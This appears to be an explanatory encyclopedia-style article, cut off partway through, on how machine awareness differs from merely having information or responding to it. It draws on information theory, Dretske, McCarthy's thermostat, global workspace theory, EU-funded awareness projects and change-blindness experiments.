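# Machine awareness: how it differs from having information and from responding to it

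## Information, response and awareness: the terms of the question

Machine awareness is the capacity of an artificial system, such as a robot, a computer program or a swarm of small machines, to register what happens around it or inside it and to use that information. Roboticists, computer scientists, philosophers and neuroscientists all use the term but have not agreed on a definition, partly because machines do many things that resemble awareness without amounting to it. A security camera stores the image of a burglar, and a supermarket door opens when a customer approaches. Hardly anyone would call either machine aware of the person in front of it, but it is hard to say what they lack.

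A warehouse robot makes the difficulty concrete. It fetches boxes along the same aisle many times a day, and since its last trip somebody has left a pallet across that aisle. At least four descriptions of the robot's next trip might be true:

- A sensor log records the blockage. The range sensor returns a short distance, the software writes a line to a file, and nobody opens the file.
- The robot swerves.
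- The robot swerves, and it also replans its route to the shelf, warns the other robots and updates its map.
- The robot represents the aisle as changed. Some state inside it stands for the fact that the aisle was open on the last trip and is closed on this one.

The items on this list can occur separately, so they do not form a ranking with awareness near the top. A toy car with a spring bumper turns away from walls but logs nothing. A robot can replan, warn and update without representing any change if it simply overwrites "open" with "closed" on its map and plans from the new map, leaving no record that the aisle was ever open. Another robot can represent the change without acting on it, for example if a maintenance program compares yesterday's map with today's and sets a flag that no other program reads. Someone who thinks awareness consists in putting information to many uses (which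 theorists call global availability) and someone who thinks it consists in representing a change as a change will disagree about whether each of these two robots is aware.

### How much information the log holds

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which he published in 1948, supplies a measure for the log. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For the state of the aisle, A, and the reading of the sensor, S, the formula is:

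I(A;S) = Σ p(a,s) · log₂ [ p(a,s) / ( p(a) · p(s) ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of an aisle state a and a reading s. p(a,s) is how often the two occur together, and p(a) · p(s) is how often they would occur together if the sensor had nothing to do with the aisle. For an unrelated sensor, these are equal for every combination, so their ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0.

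Suppose something blocks the aisle on one trip in four, and the sensor is right 90% of the time, whether the aisle is blocked or open. The sensor then reads "blocked" on 30% of trips, and the four combinations are as follows.

| Aisle | Reading | Frequency | Frequency if unrelated | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | "blocked" | 0.225 | 0.075 | +0.357 |
| blocked | "open" | 0.025 | 0.175 | −0.070 |
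| open | "blocked" | 0.075 | 0.225 | −0.119 |
| open | "open" | 0.675 | 0.525 | +0.245 |

The total is about 0.41 bits. Uncertainty about whether the aisle is blocked is 0.81 bits before any reading, so the sensor removes roughly half of it.

The calculation does not depend on whether anything reads the sensor log. The figure is still 0.41 bits if a technician cuts the cable between the log and the rest of the robot, and it is the same when the robot reacts. If the robot swerves exactly when the sensor reads "blocked", an observer who watches only the swerves also gets 0.41 bits about the aisle. Further processing of that one reading cannot raise the number, so a robot that uses it to replan, warn and redraw its map has no more information about the blockage than the unread file has. A second sensor would add bits, but it would add them to the file as well. Whatever awareness is, a robot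 will not gain it just by having more bits.

Shannon's measure is an average over all trips, and it doesn't specify what anyone can learn from a single reading. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an answer in his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As he put it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it.

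The warehouse sensor fails this strict standard. Out of every 100 trips, it reads "blocked" on 30, and the aisle is really blocked on only 22.5 of those, a probability of 0.75. So although the sensor supplies 0.41 bits on average, no reading of "blocked" carries the information that the aisle is blocked. A sensor that missed half of all pallets but never raised a false alarm would carry that information every time it read "blocked".

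Under a further clause of the definition, whether a signal carries the information also depends on what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose all the sensor's false alarms come from reflections on wet floors. If a robot has already established that the floor is dry, the same reading raises the probability to 1, so that robot gets the information from it, while a robot that has not checked the floor does not.

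Dretske gave three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that the aisle is blocked and the information that the lift is out of order, each at 0.91, without carrying the information that both are so. Second, information could be lost in copying. A log entry might depend on the sensor at 0.91 and the dispatcher's screen on the log entry at 0.91, so that each step meets the threshold but the probability from end to end drops to about 0.83. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that the person has the information either.

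In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, the philosopher Patrick Suppes called the requirement of probability 1 a mistake, but he did not think it was fatal to Dretske's plan. The requirement is awkward for machines because real sensors have error rates, and a definition under which they almost never carry information is of little use to an engineer. Dretske knew of this worry, and his answer depended on which alternatives are relevant enough to count.

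A looser notion of information is enough for comparing machines. A system has information about a change if it has an internal state that varies reliably with whether the change has happened, even if nothing uses that state. Two of Dretske's points still apply. Information in his sense exists before anyone appreciates it or knows how to extract it, as the unread log illustrates. It also depends on a lawful connection. If a lamp in another building flickers, by coincidence, on exactly the days when a pallet blocks the aisle, the lamp carries no information about the aisle, however closely the two match in last month's records.

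A response is a difference in what a system does that is caused by a difference in its input. We can test for one by changing the input and keeping everything else the same. For example, if a robot swerves around a pallet but drives straight on when the pallet is removed, the swerve was a response to the pallet. If it still swerves there because a programmer wrote a detour into its route, the swerve was not a response, even though the robot would move in exactly the same way in both cases while the pallet was there.

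Awareness, in the functional sense, is whatever a system has, beyond having information and responding to it, that justifies saying it has registered a change and can act on it flexibly. This definition is only a placeholder, because a theory still has to explain what that extra thing is.

### Other things people mean by "awareness"

In everyday English, someone who is aware of a noise normally hears it, and hearing involves felt experience. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in the state. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers recommended keeping the word "consciousness" for experience and using the less loaded "awareness" for the functional side of the mind, which concerns what information does. Most of the engineering literature has moved towards some version of this usage.

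Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, give one of the clearer functional definitions: a system is aware to the extent that it can take in information, keep it and use it to reach its goals. They remain neutral on whether any machine could be conscious. Their notion is close to what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, the availability of a state's content for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. They distinguish the two because access consciousness is availability to a subject, whereas awareness in their sense does not require a unified subject. The difference would matter for a fleet of robots, which may have no single subject. Meertens and colleagues admit that the distinction needs more work. Their fallback reason for preferring "awareness" is practical, since the public and legislators can understand the word and it does not bring in old disputes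 about animal minds.

The functional question may not be separable from the question about experience, since some researchers deny that phenomenal consciousness is anything over and above access. In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2024) treat awareness as one constituent of consciousness and suggest that the intentional use of information may already hint at some subjective experience. They also claim that a system is capable of experience if it attaches a value to the information it processes. If "value" just means a number, that cannot be right. The warehouse robot's route planner assigns a penalty to every aisle, and a higher one to an aisle with a pallet in it, but these numbers are no evidence of experience. If "value" means something like feeling good or bad, the claim is more plausible, but it assumes the experience it should establish. These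 objections don't show that functional awareness and experience in fact occur separately, but they do show that an argument from one to the other needs an additional premise. Researchers can work on the functional question without waiting for that premise.

Doctors use the word differently again, to mean one of two components of consciousness. Evers and colleagues explain that wakefulness is the level of vigilance and awareness is the content. Either can occur without the other, since patients in a vegetative state are awake but not aware, and dreamers are aware but not awake. In practice, clinicians often have to judge awareness by responsiveness, or by whether the patient can later recall an episode, which is the example *Awareness in Robots* (Sisman and Djedilbaev, 2025) gives. The minimal clinical definition requires a capacity to process information, hold it in short-term memory and,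 if needed, retrieve it from long-term memory. This works tolerably well for patients, because we already accept that humans can be aware, but it works badly for robots, because a range sensor with a log file and a search function comes close to meeting it. Evers and colleagues note that the clinical definition does not separate aware processing from unconscious processing, and they add two conditions. The system must select the relevant information, and it must use that information intentionally to reach its goals. They also require awareness to be "more than simple input-output processing", which rules out the bare swerve.

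The meaning of awareness that robotics has borrowed most directly comes from the study of pilots and other operators. Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, introduced an influential account of situation awareness in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant features of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The robot at the blocked aisle would reach the first level by detecting the pallet, the second by working out that its usual route is closed and the order will be late, and the third by predicting that the robots behind it will soon queue at the junction. In aviation the notion also applies to whole crews, who share a picture of the situation. Meertens and colleagues stress that it involves no claim about group consciousness or anyone's experience.

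Situation awareness is a useful measure, and it separates the swerving robot from better ones. But it was designed for people, and it measures how well an operator has understood a situation on the assumption that the operator can understand situations. When the operator is a machine, that assumption is in dispute, because it is not settled whether a program that computes the queue length at the junction has "understood" anything.

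### Why engineers began to ask

In June 2021 the European Innovation Council invited research proposals for its *EIC Pathfinder challenge* "Awareness inside". It asked teams to find concepts of awareness that apply to systems other than humans, and ways to recognise or measure awareness. According to the call, most researchers would agree that no truly aware artificial system existed yet, and that awareness is much more than "sensorial sophistication". Applicants also had to demonstrate that awareness makes a technology truly different, for instance in flexibility or reliability, and to work out the limits and ethics of building such technology.

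The call gave two kinds of reason for wanting aware machines. Awareness would make a system more resilient by helping it adapt its actions to particular circumstances. People may also refuse to trust robots, chatbots or decision aids to which they cannot ascribe some awareness and true understanding. These reasons require different things of a machine. The robot would need real flexibility to get round a pallet it has never encountered, but it could earn a good deal of trust merely by seeming aware.

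Eight projects won funding. In *Awareness in robotics*, Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues (2024) collected views from these projects and found that their definitions of awareness vary strongly. Four of the definitions follow, with what the warehouse robot would seem to need to meet each one.

| Project | What awareness is | What the blocked aisle would call for |
|---|---|---|
| METATOOL, on robots that invent tools | real-time understanding of the system's own sensory flows, with a focus on monitoring uncertainty | The robot tracks how sure it is that the aisle is blocked |
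| VALAWAI, on AI that respects human values | building representations of a situation and accessing them to deliberate and to explain decisions | The robot can give the blockage as its reason for the detour |
| ASTOUND, on chatbots | an internal model of the system's own state of attention; nearly a synonym for consciousness | The robot models the fact that it is attending to the pallet |
| EMERGE, on groups of very simple machines | a shared representation that emerges from the interaction of many agents; opposed to consciousness | The fleet as a whole comes to represent the closed aisle |

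These four accounts can disagree about the same system. A robot that holds a well-calibrated confidence of 0.75 in the blockage but has no model of its own attention is a promising candidate by METATOOL's account and a failure by ASTOUND's. The projects also disagree about how much is at stake. ASTOUND's *Awareness Inside* page suggests that without subjective awareness, AI may never match the human ability to focus. SymAware, another of the eight, stays close to Endsley's situation awareness, breaking it into the current state, other agents' intentions, uncertainty and risk, and does not mention experience.

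Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing could be aware. EMERGE, which ran from October 2022 to September 2026, looked for a representation of "shared existence, environment and goals" that arises among elementary machines, and robot swarms were among its main cases. A review from outside the programme, *The landscape of Collective Awareness in multi-robot systems* (2024), excludes swarms from collective awareness because each robot in a swarm has very limited knowledge of the whole. If every robot in a fleet knew only its own stretch of floor, but the fleet still rerouted itself smoothly round a pallet, it would count as aware under EMERGE's approach, which looks at what the group represents. It would not count under the review's, which requires the members to know about the group.

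The call can also be given a deflationary reading, as asking for something engineers had already built. Della Santina and colleagues quote a dictionary that defines awareness as knowledge that something exists or understanding of a situation. They observe that awareness in this sense is already widespread in robotics, since a drone that maps its surroundings would qualify. Sisman and Djedilbaev report a nearly as generous definition from robotics, the capability to perceive the environment or oneself and to respond to that input, "akin to human or animal awareness". The swerving robot meets all of this definition except possibly the last phrase, and the definition does not explain what "akin" means. Whether there were no aware machines in 2021 or many thousands therefore depended first on how awareness was defined.

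### What a criterion is and how it can fail

A criterion is a stated condition for counting a system as aware. It can fail by including systems that are not aware or excluding systems that are. "It reacts to the pallet" is too broad, because the toy car with the spring bumper reacts too. "It can describe the pallet in words" may be too narrow, since a robot with no language might do everything else we could ask of it.

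However, we can say that a criterion has failed only if we have some idea, independent of the criterion, of which systems are aware. Evers and colleagues warn against what they call the analytical fallacy, in which someone takes a theory that lacks independent support, measures the quantity it picks out, and announces the result as an empirical discovery of consciousness. The same mistake is possible with awareness. Someone could define awareness as replanning, observe that the warehouse robot replans, and report that aware robots exist. A criterion therefore has to fit cases on which people agree before they apply it. They agree that the unread log and the spring bumper are not aware, and that an alert forklift driver is aware when he sees the pallet, remembers that it was not there that morning, and goes round by the loading bay.

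A sound condition can also be tested badly. Meertens and colleagues define awareness through abilities, by which they mean reliable, non-coincidental success across varied conditions. One successful detour therefore proves little, and a tester would have to block the aisle with a pallet, a ladder and a puddle, in good light and bad, with the robot loaded and empty. A robot that copes only with pallets may have a narrow routine for them, and a single test with a pallet would overstate its ability. A robot may also have the ability but fail a single test because its camera cannot see in the dark.

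A single criterion can both accept a machine that lacks awareness and reject one that has it. Suppose an inspector accepts as aware any robot that reports in words that the aisle has changed. A programmer can meet this criterion with a simple script that prints "this aisle has changed" whenever the range sensor returns a short distance. The script doesn't compare the aisle with the previous trip, so it prints the same sentence on the tenth day of the blockage as on the first. This is called gaming, which means passing a test by a route that does not involve the property the test is meant to detect. The inspector also fails a second robot that compares the aisle with its record of the last trip, reroutes, and warns the rest of the fleet by radio, because it has no speech output.

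## The thermostat and the fuel light

A wall thermostat is far simpler than a warehouse robot. In older mechanical models, a strip of two bonded metals bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. When the strip bends far enough, it closes a switch that turns on the furnace. The bend carries information about the temperature, and turning on the furnace is a response to it. If awareness requires more than this, it should be easy to see what the thermostat lacks. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that the thermostat already has beliefs.

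### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs. He also doesn't claim that it understands the concept "too cold". We need an English sentence to describe the thermostat's state, but the state itself doesn't have that sentence's structure.

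McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict, repair or improve the machine. He admitted that we can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he did so partly as a provocation. He thought the beliefs we ascribe should be consistent, come from observation or follow from other beliefs, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals, and that we should ascribe as few as we can. A stone does nothing that a belief would help to explain, so we should ascribe none to it. Complexity alone doesn't make beliefs easier to ascribe, since McCarthy found it harder to ascribe them to a car than to a thermostat.

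McCarthy used the heating in his own house to show how this vocabulary is useful. One day it was too hot upstairs. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, so a controller "tried" to turn off the hot water and couldn't. Someone upstairs could not have told these faults apart by the heat, but describing them in terms of beliefs and attempts distinguishes them. This vocabulary also let him describe a better system, which would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. The household adapted by shutting everything down until the whole house had cooled. The heating system was physically able to do the same, but no state in it registered that the valve had failed to close.

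Later in the paper, McCarthy explains awareness as belief in certain sentences. On that definition, a thermostat that believes the room is too cold would seem to be aware that it is. But each of the thermostat's three beliefs is just a range of positions of the strip, together with its effect on the furnace. Anyone who knows these positions and effects learns nothing more about this thermostat from being told it has beliefs, so the beliefs can't be what awareness adds to information and response.

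The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would exclude the thermostat, because it allows talk of wanting and thinking only where such talk unites behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different sights and smells, and a physiologist would find nothing that all of these share and other behaviour lacks. A thermostat has only one way of warming a room, and a single mechanism explains it. McCarthy's observation that the three beliefs stay the same across all possible thermostats while the mechanisms differ is a partial answer. But it unites thermostats only as a class, and each individual thermostat still has one behaviour with one mechanism. A definition of awareness based on reliable and general abilities, like that of Meertens and colleagues, would exclude the thermostat on similar grounds.

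The thermostat holds a trace of a past change. While the room is within a degree of the set temperature, the heat is on only if the room was too cold more recently than it was too hot. An engineer could work out the room's recent history from whether the heat is on, but no part of the thermostat treats this as a fact about the past.

### Being wrong about the temperature

Dretske held that the metal strip carries information, but he didn't think that was enough for it to represent anything. Information in his sense requires certainty, so it cannot be false, but beliefs often are. A theory of representation therefore has to explain how a state can represent cold when there is none.

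Dretske took up the problem in "Misrepresentation" (1986). As Feser (2010) explains, the article begins with natural signs, which are states that something typically causes in a lawful way. Expanding metal is a natural sign of rising temperature, and spots on the face are a natural sign of measles. Such signs cannot be false, because spots caused by an allergy are not a sign of measles at all. Dretske's solution was to add a function, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating and misrepresents when it fails to indicate it. A metal strip on a scrapheap bends in the sun as it would in a thermostat, but it cannot misrepresent anything because it has no function. Once a manufacturer builds it into a thermostat, it has the function of indicating the room's temperature. If someone then leaves a candle burning underneath, the strip represents a freezing room as warm, and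 the furnace stays off.

Whether the strip has made an error depends on what its job is. The candle really has made the strip hot, so if its job is to indicate its own temperature, there is no error. Dretske discussed a living example of the same problem. Some bacteria in northern seas contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field, so that they swim downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If they are moved to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. Either the magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or they correctly indicate magnetic north and the bacteria are unlucky. Dretske thought that a creature with only one channel gives us no good reason to choose between these descriptions. To give us one, it would need several ways of detecting the same fact and the ability to learn new ones, so that no fixed list of nearby signals could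 be mistaken for what it represents.

A thermostat has one channel and learns nothing, so only its designer's purpose makes its metal strip represent the room's temperature. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske contrasted this with animals that learn. When a rat learns that a certain tone comes before a shock, the internal state that indicates the tone comes to control the rat's movements because of what it indicates. By this standard, a robot that has learned from its own collisions which sensor readings precede them is a better candidate than the thermostat.

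Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails to produce representation. Something can have the function of signalling a condition without being reliably correlated with it. A smoke alarm's job is to signal fires, but most of its alarms may be for burnt toast, in which case its sound is not a reliable sign of fire. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a different objection. Perhaps nothing is really coloured and our colour experiences are all wrong in the same way, but a theory on which a state gets its content from what it tracks has trouble allowing for this possibility. The objection does not apply to the thermostat, because its job is assigned from outside and it can therefore be consistently wrong. For example, a thermostat mounted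 above a radiator can read three degrees too high every day.

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), thought that functions could not turn a sensor into a perceiver. He distinguished registering a stimulus from perceiving an object. A system registers a stimulus if its states vary with the stimulation in a way that is useful to it. To perceive, it must also have perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent a property of a thing as the same while the stimulation changes. Suppose that the light outdoors is a hundred times as strong as the light in a room, that white paper reflects 80% of the light falling on it, and that coal reflects 5%. Coal outdoors then sends the eye about six times as much light as paper indoors (5 × 100 against 80 × 1), but the coal still looks black and the paper still looks white because the visual system separates the surface from the lighting.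 A thermostat has no such capacity, so it responds to the heat of a nearby candle as it would to a warm room.

Burge's line is a better guide to what the thermostat lacks, but crossing it is not enough for awareness. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), the neuroscientists Dehaene, Lau and Kouider describe experiments in which a photograph of a face flashes by too quickly for people to notice. The photograph still speeds up their processing of a completely different view of the same face. Some part of the viewer's brain has recognised the same person in two very different images, even though the viewer is unaware of having seen the first.

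### When the fuel light comes on

Dehaene and his co-authors begin with a driver who suddenly notices the fuel light. The driver is aware of the light, but the car isn't. When the light comes on in an ordinary car, the rest of the car carries on as before. The engine burns fuel at the same rate, and the car drives past petrol stations even if they are on its GPS map. The car has the information and much of what it would need to act on it, but the signal goes only to the lamp.

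They sort processing into three levels:

- C0, unconscious processing. A specialised module does its work and the rest of the system is none the wiser. The fuel light is at this level.
- C1, global availability. The system selects a piece of information and makes it available to many processes at once, so that it can be remembered, acted on and reported.
- C2, self-monitoring. The system obtains information about its own processing, such as how likely it is to be right, or whether it has just made a mistake.

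C0 covers a wide range of processes. People read the word "four" more quickly after a "4" they did not notice, and unnoticed signals can affect how they choose a task or hold back a movement. We therefore can't tell whether a process is above C0 from how sophisticated it is.

Behind C1 is the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. He compared the mind to a theatre, in which a spotlight picks out one actor and a large audience in the dark sees what that actor does. In a car built on this plan, the steps would be:

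1. Specialised modules for fuel, tyres, traffic and so on work side by side, each on its own data.
2. Their results compete for a workspace with very little room. A warning of brake failure would beat the fuel signal.
3. The winner stays in the workspace for a while, so that slow processes can use it.
4. The workspace broadcasts it to all the modules, including those for memory, planning and speech.
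5. The modules respond, and their results enter the next round. The navigation module might offer a petrol station four miles ahead.

Much of the evidence that brains work like this concerns the bottleneck in the second step. When a word is ambiguous, people are aware of one meaning at a time, although the brain goes on processing the other. Noticing one item can delay or prevent awareness of another that follows closely. In brain recordings, a widespread network becomes active in an all-or-none way when someone consciously sees something, while the effects of unseen stimuli tend to be small and brief.

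That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Mudrik (2025) reports an analysis in which an experiment's methods predicted which theory of consciousness it would support, regardless of its results. *Conscious machines defining questions*, a published reply to Dehaene and colleagues, objects that they leave out subjective experience, which is what most people want to know about. Neither point much affects the functional distinction here, because a car whose fuel signal reached its navigation would still differ functionally from one whose signal stopped at the lamp, even if the theory were wrong about human brains.

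For C2, Dehaene and colleagues imagine a car that keeps a list of its own programs, estimates how likely each is to succeed, and updates the estimates when a part fails. McCarthy's heating system lacked something of this kind when the valve stuck. The two upper levels can occur separately. Typists slow down after mistakes they haven't consciously noticed, which is self-monitoring without global availability. The reverse happens when a false memory comes to mind and is available for use in conversation, but the person has no sense of how unreliable it is.

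Dehaene told Science Update, a radio programme, that a car with both levels would "care" when its fuel light came on, because it would know that this was relevant, and so might use less fuel and stop at the next station. But neither level would make the car care. A broadcast makes the information that the tank is nearly empty available to every module, but it gives none of them a reason to prefer a full tank. The car would also need a goal, such as not stranding its passengers, and even McCarthy's thermostat had a goal.

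In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers summarises awareness as direct availability for global control. This is close to Block's access consciousness. The information need not be controlling anything at the moment, as long as it could. "Direct" excludes information that the system would first have to retrieve, such as a fuel history that a mechanic can download from the car. "Global" requires that the information could guide a wide range of behaviour, and the range must be wide in absolute terms. If "global" only meant "all the behaviour the system has", the thermostat would qualify, since the bend of its strip controls everything it does.

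### Information in a system and information for it

Global availability describes where a signal can go. Two older distinctions concern what the system can do with the signal once it has arrived.

In "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished information in a system from information for the system. Dennett illustrated the difference in "Learning and Labeling" (1993) with a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Evolution has in a sense built an excellent reason for doing this into the chick's wiring, but the chick has no access to the reason and cannot apply it to anything else.

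Karmiloff-Smith had found the same limit when she asked children to draw "a man that does not exist". Children of three or four can have a fluent routine for drawing a person, but they can only run it from start to finish. Around five they can leave out a leg, and a year or two later they can swap an arm and a leg. From the beginning, the routine contained the knowledge that people have legs, but at first the child couldn't use that knowledge for anything else. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith explained the change as redescription, in which the mind recodes what is buried in a routine into a form whose parts other processes can use.

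Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, points out that the drawings fit another explanation equally well. The child may keep the old representations and acquire new processes that can find where one part of the routine ends and the next begins. Carassa and Tirassa likewise argue that the redescription model is about how a mind uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. An engineer could improve the car in the same two ways, by adding a second, more portable copy of the fuel signal or a planner that can access the original. Finding a readable copy of the signal in the car's computer therefore doesn't show that the car can use it.

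Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, had drawn a similar distinction within the human mind. One of his examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed each eye a grid of random black and white dots. The grids were identical except that Julesz had shifted one patch sideways in one of them, and people saw that patch as nearer or farther away than the rest. Some state in the visual system must register the shift, but the viewers could not say why they saw the difference in depth. Stich called such states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves, subdoxastic, meaning "below belief".

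Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief, combined with suitable others, can lead to any other. Subdoxastic states are isolated from these inferences. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believed that English had the rule, you would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in the part of your brain that handles grammar, you won't draw that conclusion.

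The fuel signal is isolated in the same way, since it only controls the lamp. The driver can combine her belief that the tank is nearly empty with her belief that the last petrol station closes at ten, or that her brother borrowed the car yesterday, and each pair supports a different conclusion. Stich's second mark of belief, access to consciousness, doesn't help with machines because whether they have such access is what is in doubt.

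Gilbert Harman, another philosopher, had counted even the stimulation of the retina as belief, because the perceiver uses it in inference. Stich was willing to accept that inference occurs even at that stage, but he objected that if psychologists used "belief" so broadly, they would need a new word for the states that people can report and reason from freely. The same objection applies to McCarthy's thermostat, because if we call the state of its strip a belief, we need another word for the driver's state.

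### How many modules are enough?

If awareness depends only on where a signal can go, adding wires should be able to create it. In the car whose low-fuel signal only lights a lamp, an engineer could run three more wires from that signal: one to turn off the heated seats, one to limit the top speed, and one to write the fuel level to a file. Four parts of the car would then receive the signal, but together they would have no more information about the tank than the lamp had alone, and each would work like a small thermostat. Few people would say that the car had become aware of anything, but it is less clear what a defender of the availability account should say.

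Perhaps it matters which modules receive the signal. One wire to a route planner that already takes account of traffic, opening hours and the driver's appointments does more than three wires to switches. This seems right, but it means that counting the modules that receive the signal was a mistake, and we still have to explain how the planner differs from a switch.

A second reply is that awareness comes in degrees, so each wire adds a little. Some psychologists think the move from unconscious to conscious knowledge is gradual in this way. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* describes a proposal by Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez that the quality of a representation depends on how long it lasts, how distinct it is from others, and how strong it is, where strength includes the number of modules involved. On this view, there is no threshold number of modules for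 awareness. The drawback is that the wire to the heated seats makes the car slightly more aware of its fuel, and the thermostat, with one consumer, may have a little awareness too.

Dehaene and colleagues can't easily give this reply, because in their theory an item either gets into the workspace or doesn't. Their threshold doesn't answer the question either, since it determines whether a signal gets in, and a machine with only two modules could have a sharp threshold for broadcasting to both.

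The most promising reply is that an aware system can put information to uses that nobody fixed in advance. Suppose the car has four warnings, for low fuel, a closed road, a sleeping child and a late appointment, and each is wired to three modules. Each of these twelve connections works the same way regardless of the other warnings. But when the fuel is low, there are eight possible combinations of the other three warnings, and the sensible reaction may differ for each. With a sleeping child and no appointment, the car might take the quiet road to a more distant station. It could make that choice with a planner that receives all four signals together, but not with twelve separate reflexes.

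A programmer could fake it by writing out the best reaction to all eight combinations in a table. To detect this, a tester has to go beyond the table, for instance by installing a hotel-booking program after the car has left the factory. Suppose the tank is nearly empty late at night and every petrol station is shut. If the car suggests a hotel beside a station that opens at six, and nobody wrote a rule connecting fuel with hotels, then the information about the fuel was available in the sense that matters. The child does much the same with her drawing routine when she leaves out a leg for the first time.

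"Not fixed in advance" has to mean that no designer or training process set up that particular link, and that the use follows from what the signal stands for together with the car's goals and other information. The outcome need not be left open, since a planner may be entirely deterministic. This condition is hard to check, because when a machine has learned from millions of examples, an outsider may have no way to tell which links the training set up. Novelty is also a matter of degree. Dennett notes that a trained pianist will probably be better than a beginner at the pedals of an organ, although only the pianist's hands have practised, so even a skill that seems specific to the fingers carries over to some extent.

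The system doesn't actually have to do anything new, either. A driver who always reacts to the fuel light by stopping at the same station is aware of it, because she could have done something else if that station had been shut. Stich makes a similar point about a temporarily paralysed woman, who can't answer questions but still has her beliefs and can reason from them. McCarthy wanted to say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so might help someone repair it. The paralysed woman can still use what she knows in other ways, but the thermostat's only use for its information was to control the furnace, which it can no longer do.

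## People who miss changes and people with blindsight

Nobody has built a machine that everyone accepts as aware, so the clearest evidence of what awareness adds to information and response comes from people. People can usually say what they have noticed. When they say they noticed nothing, an experimenter can check whether they had the information anyway and whether it affected what they did. In change blindness, people miss large changes in front of them, sometimes even though they have stored what was there before and after. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

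### Changes that people miss

When something in a scene suddenly moves or vanishes, the movement draws the eye to the right place. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, removed this help with the flicker method. They showed a photograph twice, then an altered version twice, each time for 240 milliseconds, with a grey blank of 80 milliseconds between images. The cycle repeated for up to a minute. Each blank made the whole screen flicker, which masked the signal from the one spot that had changed. The observers knew something was changing and had to say what it was, so they could not succeed by guessing.

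The changes were large. An object might disappear and reappear, turn from blue to red, or shift by several degrees. Five other people had described each photograph beforehand, and an object counted as central if at least three of them mentioned it and marginal if none did. Observers needed 7.3 alternations on average, or 4.7 seconds, to find a change to a central object. They needed 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, for marginal objects, although these changes covered a slightly larger area. A few changes took more than 80 alternations. Without the blanks, observers needed 1.4 alternations, or less than a second.

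Rensink and colleagues then showed each version for 560 milliseconds without a break, because committing a picture to memory takes about 400 and the original 240 might have been too short. Observers were hardly any faster. They did find the changing object quickly when a word on the screen named it in advance, which suggests that the flicker hadn't made the objects hard to see. The experimenters concluded that people perceive a change only in an object they are attending to, and that new input overwrites whatever they have stored about the rest.

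Even people who are attending to an object can miss a change in it. In an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin reported in 1998, a man with a map asked pedestrians on the Cornell University campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between him and the pedestrian. Behind the door, the man changed places with one of the carriers, who went on asking for directions. The two men wore different clothes, had clearly different voices and differed in height by about five centimetres. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change.

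Those who noticed were all about the same age as the experimenters, and those who did not were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look at the individual features of someone from their own group but see a stranger from another group only as a member of that group. They repeated the experiment on student pedestrians, with both men dressed as construction workers. This time only 4 of the 12 noticed the swap. One student who missed it explained that she had seen the man only as a construction worker. She had stored some information about the first man, but it was equally true of the second.

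A later experiment shows that people may store a detail and still miss a change to it. An experimenter carrying a red-and-white striped basketball asked pedestrians for directions, and a passing group secretly took the ball from him. Most pedestrians did not report a change. When the experimenter then asked what he had been carrying, most of them remembered a basketball, and some could describe its unusual colours.

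### Two memories and no comparison

Someone who misses a change may never have stored the old state, may have lost it when the new one arrived, or may have stored both and failed to compare them. In the first two cases the person lacks information needed to detect the change, but in the third only the comparison is missing. Simons and Rensink (2004) warn that researchers have often misjudged what they can infer from change blindness, and the easiest mistake is to assume that people who miss a change have stored nothing.

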